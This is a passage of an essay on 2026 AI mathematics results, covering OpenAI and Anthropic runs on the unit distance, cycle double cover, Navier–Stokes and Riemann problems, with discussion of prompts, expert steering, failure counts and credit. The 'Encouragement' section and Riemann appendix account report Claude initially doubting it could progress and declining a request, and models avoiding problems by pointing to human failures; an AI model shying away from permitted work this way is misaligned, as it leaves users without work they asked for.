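and this exponent doesn't shrink as n grows. With A = 1,000 and B = 2, it would be about 0.1. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues it is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which still disproves the conjecture. Sawin's value of 0.014 came from a further refinement.

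### Why people had missed it

Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system. Sawin explains that a mathematician would probably not have got from Erdős's approach to the model's by small steps. Replacing the Gaussian integers with another fixed number field gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that trying a whole sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

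According to Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, a human solution would have required a good mathematician to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worth generalising the old construction to other number fields, and know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems would complete the proof. Bloom had put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems in April, partly to show that not all of them were easy, and didn't expect a model to solve it a month later.

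OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's working. Arul Shankar notes that most of it is devoted to constructing a counterexample rather than proving the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, but once it reached the crucial one, it worked out the proof methodically. It used many primes, though Sawin later saw that one is enough, and a kind of field that made the argument slightly more difficult.

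Gowers used the result to try out his idea of measuring a problem's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to solve it. The first hint is to look for a counterexample, and a second, equally generic, would lead an expert to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. More might be needed, but Gowers has the impression that the hints would be fairly short in total, and he guesses that a famous 2010s proof about the number of different distances between points would need much longer ones. He had at first misheard the news and spent an evening thinking that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had disproved it, because he could more easily imagine a model finding a counterexample while still lacking some essential ability.

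The nine mathematicians differ on how much this shows about the model. Shankar credits it with original, ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and told them to look for one, but she adds that nobody had a reason to do so until a proof existed. Both views are compatible with the hint count. Even if the hints are short, nobody gave them to the model, whereas James Lee's prompt for Nesterov's method pointed GPT-5 Pro towards the decisive idea. The unit distance run is therefore better evidence than Lee's that a model can find a plan as well as carry one out.

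### A prompt for 64 agents

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. In a graph (a network of points and links), a cycle is a closed loop that visits no point twice, and a cycle double cover is a collection of cycles that uses every link exactly twice. In the graph formed by a cube's edges, the outlines of the six faces are a cycle double cover, since every edge borders two faces. No cycle can contain a bridge, which is a link whose removal would disconnect part of the graph. The conjecture states that every finite graph without bridges has a cycle double cover.

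OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* gives the full text. It defines the terms, states the theorem, and tells the model to assume that a complete proof exists. Proofs of special cases do not count, nor do reductions to another unproved conjecture. Most of the rest concerns how a root agent should manage up to 64 others:

- Start with many different approaches, and don't tell most agents which one currently looks best.
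- Keep a register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea, and move agents away from crowded ones.
- Mark a route as blocked when it depends on a lemma as hard as the conjecture, and reopen it only for a new idea.
- Have adversarial agents check every candidate proof for listed errors, such as loops that use a link twice or arguments that assume the conjecture.
- Accept only concrete lemmas, constructions, equations or counterexamples from agents, not status reports.
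- Search the web only for background and standard theorems, not for a solution or for whether the problem is open.
- Spend at least eight hours before considering giving up.

The prompt gives some mathematical guidance, but no hint at the proof itself. The instruction to assume that a proof exists directs the model toward proving the statement rather than disproving it. The prompt also names general strategies, including flows, embeddings and decompositions, and its list of errors reflects knowledge of how proofs in this area go wrong. By Gowers's measure this guidance adds little, because an expert would try the same things anyway. The warning about equally hard lemmas addresses a problem that also wasted many runs of AlphaProof Nexus, where similar instructions had no effect.

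The advice to keep agents apart makes sense for the same reason that coverage does. Sixty-four agents that share one attractive but wrong idea are little more likely to succeed than one, while agents with different ideas can fail independently. We can't tell from the prompt alone whether this advice made the difference. Testing that would require running the same model with the same amount of computing but only a plain statement of the problem.

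The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the run took just under an hour. So the model can't have met the eight-hour minimum in clock time, although 64 agents could have done several dozen hours of work between them.

The proof is short, which surprised the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the proof contains few new ideas and mostly combines methods that people had already tried. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suspects that a problem's reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because it leads experts and students to spend less time on the problem. He expects models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. *Beyond the Library* presents a formal version of the proof in 5,713 lines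 of Lean.

### An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's best-documented unguided run began with a far less detailed request. In August 2026 the company announced a result about the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers. Its zeros, the inputs at which it equals 0, determine how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had already proved this for at least 41.6 percent of them, and an unreleased research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent.

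Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself and let it make all the mathematical choices. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, tested claims against known zeros thousands of times and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, somewhat more than the highest estimate for a typical result in OpenAI's October release.

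Claude found that several earlier results could be combined, though it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros of the zeta function are spaced. These techniques assumed the hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros are on the critical line, so they couldn't be used to prove how many are. Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, had recently removed this assumption. Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

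The link between them is a quadratic form that goes back to André Weil, a rule that assigns a number to each function in a certain space. Zeros on the line contribute to its positive part and zeros off the line to its negative part. Claude applied an inequality that uses only averages to bound the form's rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the form isn't zero.

Averages can give a lower bound on the rank, which is the number of nonzero values in a list called the eigenvalues. If k numbers add up to S, their squares add up to at least $S^2/k$. So if the eigenvalues add up to 10 and their squares to 20, at least five of them are nonzero, even if we don't know any of them individually. Number theorists already knew how to compute the corresponding averages for the zeta function. In Anthropic's account, the decisive step was to treat the positive and negative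 parts together, in the whole space, instead of separating them first.

Claude had subagents look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and search 54 papers to see whether it was already known. It also recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, checked it and wrote a shorter version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Another Anthropic employee worked with Claude on a Lean proof, which passed a check by a standard tool that compares such proofs with the intended statement.

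In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, said that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seems to provide. He saw no way to get from these methods to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a bound of 100 percent would not have proved the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up zero percent of the total. Perfect squares, for example, are infinite in number but make up zero percent of whole numbers. In November, Alpöge's Lean-checked proof of the full hypothesis superseded the new bound.

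Sutherland considered the result further evidence that AI can do interesting research, not just solve the problems it is given. Nobody had asked Claude for a better bound. However, a model that can report anything worthwhile it finds has more ways to succeed than one with a fixed target. An improvement to some other bound on the zeros might have led to a similar announcement. The run is therefore weaker evidence of how reliably the model can improve a bound named in advance, though the bound it did improve was well known.

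### Encouragement

Anthropic suggests that Sumner's messages helped Claude get past an initial tendency to doubt that it could make progress. Its plausible explanation for the tendency is that the model's training text describes such problems as very hard and AI models as limited. According to Scientific American, many mathematicians have similarly seen models try to avoid a problem by pointing to humans' failed attempts. Sutherland thinks most of OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture serves to make the model put in the necessary effort.

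The evidence that the encouragement itself mattered is weak, because two sessions can't separate its effect from the effects of more computing and a second try. Claude's second attempt used about 60 subagents and went much deeper than the first. And if each session had a 10 percent chance of finding something, a second session would succeed one time in ten whatever message came before it.

To test whether the wording of encouragement matters, researchers could start many runs from the same point with the same token limit, giving half the message "believe in yourself" and the other half a neutral "continue". If both groups did equally well, the message would matter only because it keeps the model running, which a harness can do automatically. If the encouraged runs did better with the same number of tokens, the wording would have changed how the model used them.

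The Clever Hans objection is weak here, because "keep going" contains no mathematics and Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, could hardly have signalled which ideas were right. But he did decide when to stop, which was also one of Ryu's contributions to the work on Nesterov's method. If Sumner had ended the run after 650 failures, there would have been no result to announce.

Telling a model to assume that a proof exists is more than encouragement, because the assumption could be false. It was true for the cycle double cover conjecture, and it saved the model from looking for a counterexample. Giving the same instruction for the unit distance conjecture would have meant asking the model to prove a false statement. Most experts believed that conjecture too, so a person writing the prompt could easily have made this mistake.

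### The October 2026 release

The 372 groups of results that OpenAI released on 6 October, out of about 4,000 problems posed, comprise 722 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues examined the release four days later:

| Category | Number of groups | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fully solved, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 63% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 27% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% |
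| Counterexample to a general claim | 78 | 21% |

The last two rows overlap with the others. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements match the original problems.

Errors can spread within the release because some results depend on others. One manuscript concerns polynomial equations such as y² = x³ − 2 and shows that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, but the question for fractions was still open. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and a serious error in either would leave it incomplete.

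OpenAI's average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing mostly reflects runs with one agent and one prompt. The repository lists an exception, a theorem that excludes zeros of the zeta function from part of the region where they could lie. Leech and colleagues report that this theorem did not come from the standard procedure, and they infer that it used far more than three hours of computing. The average can be three hours even if one result took much longer. For example, if 371 results took two hours each and one took 374 hours, the average would be three.

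OpenAI published prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning, which Leech and colleagues distinguish from the full working. For the other results, readers have to take OpenAI's word that the prompts contained no mathematical hints. Ten prompts drawn at random would be a useful but small sample. If one in five of all the prompts contained a hint, a random ten would include none about 11 percent of the time. If someone selected the ten deliberately, they could be even less representative.

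### Why the number of attempts matters

A published proof shows that a model solved a problem at least once, but estimating how often it solves problems of that kind also requires counting its failures. Wood notes that the unit distance result leaves out the times AI produced a wrong proof. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, the essayist vzocca argues that even a proof produced in one shot could be one lucky success among an unknown number of runs. OpenAI's later measurements of the success rate on the unit distance problem partly answer that objection, but they don't cover the other problems in the collection.

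Companies have disclosed more about some runs than others:

| Run | What people supplied | Computing | Disclosed about failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | A collection of Erdős problems | One response | Success rates for this problem only |
| Cycle double cover (July) | A two-page prompt | Up to 64 agents for just under an hour | Nothing in the published prompt |
| Ten advances (August) | Ten long-standing problems | Under 2,000 dollars per solution | Not the number of problems tried |
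| Zeta zeros (August) | A request and encouragement | 31 million output tokens | 650 failed ideas |
| October release | About 4,000 problems | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Total number of problems posed |

OpenAI called the August results "a selection". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent 2,000 dollars on without solving them, and said he wanted to see the prompts. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge then reported that the public model Claude Fable had reproduced roughly half of the ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. That suggests the abilities weren't unique to OpenAI's model. But another model had just solved these ten problems, so Fable would probably solve a much smaller share of open problems in general.

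By the October figures, the model succeeded on 372 of 4,000 problems, or 9.3 percent, if each group of results counts as one success. It fully solved about 6 percent. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each group of results took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro rather than three.

The failures also affect how much readers can trust the proofs that only people or models have checked. If the model produced a plausible but wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 remaining problems, and OpenAI's checks let 1 percent of those through, the release would contain 36 wrong results. If the formal statements are right, none of these would be among the 156 groups with complete Lean proofs, so they would make up a sixth of the other groups. The real figures may be much better, but readers can't work them out from the successes alone.

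Even when the number of attempts is known, a success rate can be misleading if nobody knows how hard the problems were. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The lower rate does not necessarily mean the model became worse. For example, a model that solved 45 percent of 400 carefully chosen problems and 5 percent of 3,600 others would solve 9 percent overall. A company can raise its success rate by posing easier problems, which is why AGMAI asked for reports of failures on problems of similar difficulty. Bolzano's developers reported results separately for each source of their 3,800 questions, which makes differences between groups of problems easier to see.

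### Choices that people still made

Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance result, observes that the best autonomous results have come from models going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. A mathematician instead chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. People wrote these lists. Erdős had posed the unit distance problem precisely and offered $500 for a proof or disproof, so the model received a clear question that mathematicians already considered important. In the zeta-zero run, Claude chose its own target, but within the subject Sumner had named.

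People also decide which outputs are worth an expert's time. OpenAI researchers Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney asked Litt to check the unit distance proof because he knew the number theory it uses, and he was soon convinced. Victor Wang, another of the nine, says the checking went smoothly partly because the argument fits on a few pages, and that experts might have been less willing to check a longer one. Wood warns that it will often be easier for models to convince people that they have a proof than to find a correct one.

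A correct proof can also be misreported as new. According to vzocca, an OpenAI executive posted in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom found that the model had located existing solutions that his website didn't yet list. This was useful, but the executive had misdescribed it, and deleted the post within days.

People also do part of the work of crediting earlier research. Bloom praised the cycle double cover proof but criticised its lack of citations. Wood raised the same concern about the unit distance manuscript, which didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. If a person had written it, readers would assume that the author didn't know that work, but a model has probably seen it in training. Maynard commended Anthropic for crediting earlier researchers in its announcement of the zeta-zero result, and Claude later revised its paper to add historical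 context.

Whether to run such tests at all is also disputed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered AGMAI's objection by arguing that it needs these evaluations to develop better tools for mathematicians. More than two dozen Fields medallists had signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. As long as the October model remains internal, outsiders can check its proofs but can't give it their own problems.

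## The same problems with and without expert steering

In First Proof, mathematicians outside the AI companies choose the problems, and a company can enter a model that it hasn't released. Models have therefore tried the same problems with and without expert steering. In 2026, models also worked on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, both in long sessions steered by an expert and in large runs without one. In all three cases, though, steering wasn't the only difference between the attempts.

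### First Proof

The 11 mathematicians who run First Proof wanted to know whether models can prove lemmas, the intermediate statements that lead up to a larger theorem. For the first round, in early 2026, they took ten lemmas from papers they had written but not yet released and gave everyone a week to try them. The rules didn't allow people to help the models. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports the results:

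| Entrants | What they used | Lemmas apparently proved |
|---|---|---|
| The First Proof team, before the round | The best public models | 2 |
| Amateurs and mathematicians, during the week | Public models in harnesses | 1 more |
| OpenAI | An unreleased model | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed |

OpenAI's model and Google's Aletheia together solved as many as eight of the lemmas, at least in part. If all eight solutions are complete, both systems proved only three of the same lemmas, while OpenAI's model alone proved two and Aletheia alone proved three.

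OpenAI's five proofs can't be clearly classed as produced with or without expert steering. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the company's researchers broke the rules by prompting the model during the attempt, and that they kept no clear record of the exchanges. As a result, nobody can tell whether they only told the model to keep going or also pointed out wrong steps. OpenAI later said it had found a technique that gives similar results without human help, but it had tried this on only one of the proofs. Google published its method and said that nobody had intervened in its run, though the organisers had no way to verify this.

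The public harnesses, which let several models criticise one another's work, raised the number of problems solved from two to three, though their builders may also have steered the models. With only ten problems, small differences mean little in any case. A system with an even chance of solving each problem would solve six or more about 38 percent of the time, so Google's lead of one over OpenAI is no evidence that Aletheia was better.

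The gap between three and eight is harder to dismiss, but the companies may have had better models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians. They also needed people to find the good proofs. According to Daniel Litt, the models also produced thousands of pages of garbage, with overstated versions of published theorems or errors buried in tedious calculations.

For the second round, the First Proof team announced stricter rules. A company with an unreleased model would have to package it so that the team could prompt it directly, and anonymous reviewers, paid with money from grants and AI companies, would judge the proofs. These rules prevent a company's staff from helping during a run. But the round would still test the model and its harness together, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

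In the third round, where nobody helped, the best harness passed nine problems and a single call to GPT-6 Astra passed seven. In both rounds, a public model on its own came within one or two problems of the best public harness. A single call in October passed five more problems than the best public models of early 2026. The October problems were different and may have been easier, but the comparison suggests that most of the progress came from better models.

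Entrants in First Proof also know that every lemma has a proof, because somebody has already written one. People working on an open problem usually lack that assurance, but OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations began with a rumour that seemed to provide it.

### Four versions of one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity and p its pressure at each point, they are

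$$\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u-\nu\Delta u+\nabla p=f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, and f is an external force such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. A solution "blows up" if the motion starts smoothly but the speed somewhere grows without limit in finite time. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion, which makes a blow-up harder to produce.

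In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Charles Fefferman's official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles the problem. In statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth when there is no external force, in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). In C and D, the motion can break down in those same two settings, but a smooth external force is allowed. Because C allows a force and A does not, both could be true.

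Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent several years on blow-ups with a force. Tao (2026) explains their strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. They start with a harmless flow and the force it requires. Near the intended blow-up time, they add a correction that varies rapidly in space. This correction makes the flow more extreme but requires only a little extra force. They repeat this with corrections that vary more and more rapidly. Together, the corrections make the flow blow up, but the total force must remain smooth.

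Making the force smooth is the difficult part, because a smooth force has derivatives of every order. If a correction oscillates λ times over a unit of length, each derivative multiplies its size by roughly λ. If the corrections to the force shrink like 1/λ², their slopes shrink like 1/λ, but their second derivatives don't shrink at all, so the total force has no well-behaved second derivative. For the force to be smooth, the corrections must shrink faster than every power of 1/λ. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but with a rough force.

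### A year of steering and 88 hours of agents

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge started from that work. They worked for almost a year with Claude and Codex, the latter mainly running GPT-5.6 Sol. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that progress was slow for most of that time. The breakthrough came on 15 August, and a week later they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations.

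On 7 September they released blow-up results with a smooth force for the three-dimensional Euler equations and two simpler models of fluid motion. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already handled one of the simpler models. Tao wrote that day that the new variant of their method would very probably extend to Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI announced its own proof the next day. Its effort had begun on 1 September, when its researchers heard that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI then set agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups of agents received statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D.

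The staff also posed some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can blow up without any force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and showed them the Euler proof. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. The agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started, which was at most about 38 hours after the Euler proof. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

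This run doesn't fully fit the definition of an unguided run. OpenAI reports that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so the staff may not have supplied any mathematical ideas. But the staff chose an easier problem, recognised that its solution made another problem more promising, and passed ideas from one group to the next. Ryu made the same kinds of decisions in his three evenings on Nesterov's method. A harness could automate some of these decisions.

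OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* presents the proof, in which a flow starts from rest and forms a vortex where fluid spirals inward and escapes along the axis. At a time τ before the blow-up, the vortex has a radius of about $\tau^{1/2}$, a height of about $\tau^{1/2-h}$ and a speed of about $\tau^{-1/2-h}$, where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. When the remaining time falls by a factor of 10,000, the speed rises about a hundredfold and the volume falls about a millionfold. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the vortex's energy falls about a hundredfold even though its speed grows without limit.

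Any flow satisfies the equations if the force is defined as whatever is left over from the other terms. The difficulty is keeping that force smooth. It grows without limit in a ring around the vortex, so the proof adds small oscillating pulses there. These draw energy from the surrounding flow and carry the right amount of momentum to cancel the unbounded part. Quanta Magazine writes that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Fefferman calls them the heroes of the story, but the paper's section on earlier work doesn't mention them.

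The two sides, and later Matei Coiculescu, proved blow-ups for these equations:

| Announced in 2026 | By | Equations | External force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Euler, and two simpler models | Smooth |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Euler | None |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes (statements C and D) | Smooth |
| 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | None |
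| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None |

The two efforts differed in more than expert steering, so the gap between a year and 88 hours doesn't show that a mathematician slows a model down. OpenAI described its internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", while Buckmaster and Alpöge had relied mainly on an older public model. OpenAI also used far more parallel computing than an academic could pay for, and it started after hearing that somebody had succeeded. With the internal model, Buckmaster and Alpöge might have needed only days.

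### The rumour as a hint

The rumour was partly wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a Millennium problem, but it was still some evidence that such problems had come within reach. Suppose a company gives its model a 2 percent chance of being able to solve a certain problem, then hears a rumour that is 20 times as likely if the model can solve it as if it can't. The chance rises to about 29 percent. That increase can decide whether anyone makes an attempt that costs millions of dollars.

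The rumour was a short mathematical hint, like the one about Nikodym sets in AlphaEvolve's prompt. It named no method, and OpenAI didn't need to know whether to look for a proof or a disproof because it assigned the statements to separate groups of agents. Covering four statements instead of one takes at most four times as many agents, which corresponds to two bits of information. Willison compares the situation to computer security, where hearing that a program has an unknown flaw can be enough for people to send agents to look for it.

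A more specific hint would have been to use a force. Martínez-Zoroa says that most other groups were working on the problem without one, as Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* But the official description includes two options that allow a force, C and D, and OpenAI had given them to some of its agents, so it didn't need to be told that using a force was promising.

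### Could user data have reached the model?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had been trained on them. According to his statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

OpenAI writes that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it can't rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly.

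The denial covers looking up the drafts during the run, while the concession is about training. The dates mean the drafts could have affected the model through training, since the pair's breakthrough came on 15 August and OpenAI's new model began training on 28 August, but they don't show that this happened. The Euler results are evidence against simple copying, because OpenAI's agents proved the version without a force and the pair had announced the version with one. Drafts in the training data could still have made the model better at this kind of problem without giving it a proof to copy.

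OpenAI could narrow the question by searching its training data for the drafts. It could also give the problem to a model of similar strength trained only on data that predates the pair's project, though such a model may not exist. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished work. If they stop, there will be fewer examples of experts steering the best models.

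### The loophole, and how November closed it

Many specialists think OpenAI answered the less interesting version of the question. They want to know whether a fluid can blow up by its own motion, without a contrived external force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem was not. Córdoba disagrees that a force is unnatural, since every known fluid is subject to one. On 17 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the external force.

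Fefferman's description allows a force, and OpenAI proved what statement C requires, so the dispute isn't about whether the proof is correct or whether Lean checked the wrong statement. The case is more like the Erdős problems on which Aletheia chose the reading that was easiest to answer, except that here the easier reading was an official option that the experts had known about for 26 years.

Alpöge and Buckmaster then proved in November that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that their proof follows one of the routes experts had expected to work. A computer finds an approximate flow that repeats its pattern on smaller and smaller scales, and rigorous error estimates then show that an exact solution lies close to it. This approach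 does not extend OpenAI's method. Both November results came with Lean proofs and involved heavy use of AI.

The steered collaboration therefore ended up with the stronger theorem, ten weeks after OpenAI's. This doesn't show which way of working is better either, because by November the pair knew that a blow-up with a force was possible, had OpenAI's proof to study, and may have had better models than in the summer.

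### Four attempts on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1 lie on the strip's centre line, at 1/2. Models attempted it, or came close to it, in each month from August to November 2026.

In the first session, in August, Sumner gave encouragement but no mathematical help, and the only result was the new bound on the zeros. Claude, which Anthropic names as the author of *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (2026), describes the session in an appendix to the paper. Claude began by declining Sumner's request for a leap of faith. The first session left 106 ideas that survived review, but these were restatements of known theorems, statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, numerical checks, or near tautologies.

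Claude then had 23 agents try different approaches. Each had to test its method on functions that resemble the zeta function but violate the corresponding hypothesis, because a method that also "proves" the hypothesis for those functions must contain an error. Most agents reported a precise reason why their approach couldn't work. Claude's own assessment was that the attempts had converged on the known central difficulty without making progress on it.

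Anthropic's records of this work list a "theta tower" and an approach through Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory, among the abandoned ideas. The November proof uses long chains of theta lifts and bounds of the Iwasawa type. Despite the similar names, the abandoned ideas may have had little to do with the later ones. But the August model could evidently recall these tools and didn't find a way to make them work.

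OpenAI's agents next attempted the Riemann hypothesis, one of the open Millennium problems they worked on in early September until staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes. The attempt may have been short, and OpenAI announced no proof from it.

In October, OpenAI released a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Since the zeros in the critical strip are symmetric about its middle, none of them have real part below 1/8 either, so the result rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Until then, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver that narrows farther up the strip. Leech and colleagues explain that the number of primes below $x$ therefore differs from the predicted value by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. For $x=10^{40}$, that bound is about $10^{35}$, compared with about $10^{20}$ under the Riemann hypothesis.

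The October theorem complements the August bound, which shows that about two thirds of the zeros are on the line but doesn't restrict where in the strip the others can be. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, called the theorem a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. The paper introduces a new sieve, a method for selecting numbers by their prime factors, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The theorem didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it's unclear how much people guided the work.

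Alpöge finished the proof of the full hypothesis on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the timeline in Alpöge's announcement starts on 6 October with an OpenAI result, a "Stepanov determinant". So the steered proof came after OpenAI's mass release and used something from it as a starting point. This timeline covers only 41 days, so the months of work with Claude that Quanta described evidently included other problems.

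Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on the hypothesis without AI. His draft of more than 900 pages was unfinished when Alpöge announced the Lean proof, and Williams reports that mathematicians are still working through it.

### Whose ideas were they?

The passages Mowshowitz quotes from Alpöge's announcement give some idea of who contributed what. By Alpöge's account, Alpöge had Claude join in trying to combine two quite different ideas from a "toy setting", a simpler model of the problem. Alpöge then guided the work to the corresponding full-scale setting. From there Claude took over more and more of the mathematics, and near the end it "far outpaced" Alpöge.

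Alpöge describes only one of Claude's contributions in detail, and it concerns an argument by Sergei Stepanov. The argument proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, where the problem amounts to counting a curve's points accurately. Stepanov builds a function that is zero to a high order at the curve's points, just as x³ is zero to order 3 at x = 0. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting a zero of order M as M zeros. So if the function has zeros of order M at N points, N is at most D/M. In a well-known version of the argument, for a field with q elements, M is √q.

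The order of a zero shows up in derivatives, and whole numbers don't have derivatives, so the argument doesn't carry over directly to ordinary primes. Ideas from the toy setting led Alpöge and Claude to try long chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns an automorphic form, which is a highly symmetric function, into another on a different space, and each lift in the chain plays the role of one unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed that the chain for a sum over the primes up to X should have about √X lifts, which means a million lifts for X = 10¹².

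Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, but also asks what else the length could have been. The choice does look natural with Stepanov's √q in mind, but it may have been much less natural to somebody who had not yet decided that theta lifts should replace multiplicity. Alpöge credits "us" with the decision to use chains at all, and the quoted passages don't settle who first had the two ideas in the toy setting.

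| Contribution | Credited to |
|---|---|
| Combining two ideas from the toy setting | Alpöge |
| Finding the corresponding full-scale situation | Alpöge |
| Trying chains of theta lifts | Both |
| Making the chain about √X lifts long | Claude |
| Tens of further surprising steps | Claude |

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) shows that the chains of √X lifts help to produce an upper bound of about √x on certain sums over primes, over long ranges of x. A zero with real part above 1/2 would make these sums exceed the bound, so no such zero exists. The symmetry of the zeros then rules out real parts below 1/2. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the bound, so Claude's suggestion concerned the central part of the proof.

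The evidence for this division of labour is an account by one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude and wrote with open admiration for it. Alpöge has reasons to be generous to Claude, but describing its role this way also meant giving up some personal credit for solving the most famous open problem in mathematics. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files of the Lean proof with help from Claude Code and found no errors. This is strong evidence for the theorem, but neither the proof nor the check shows who contributed what.

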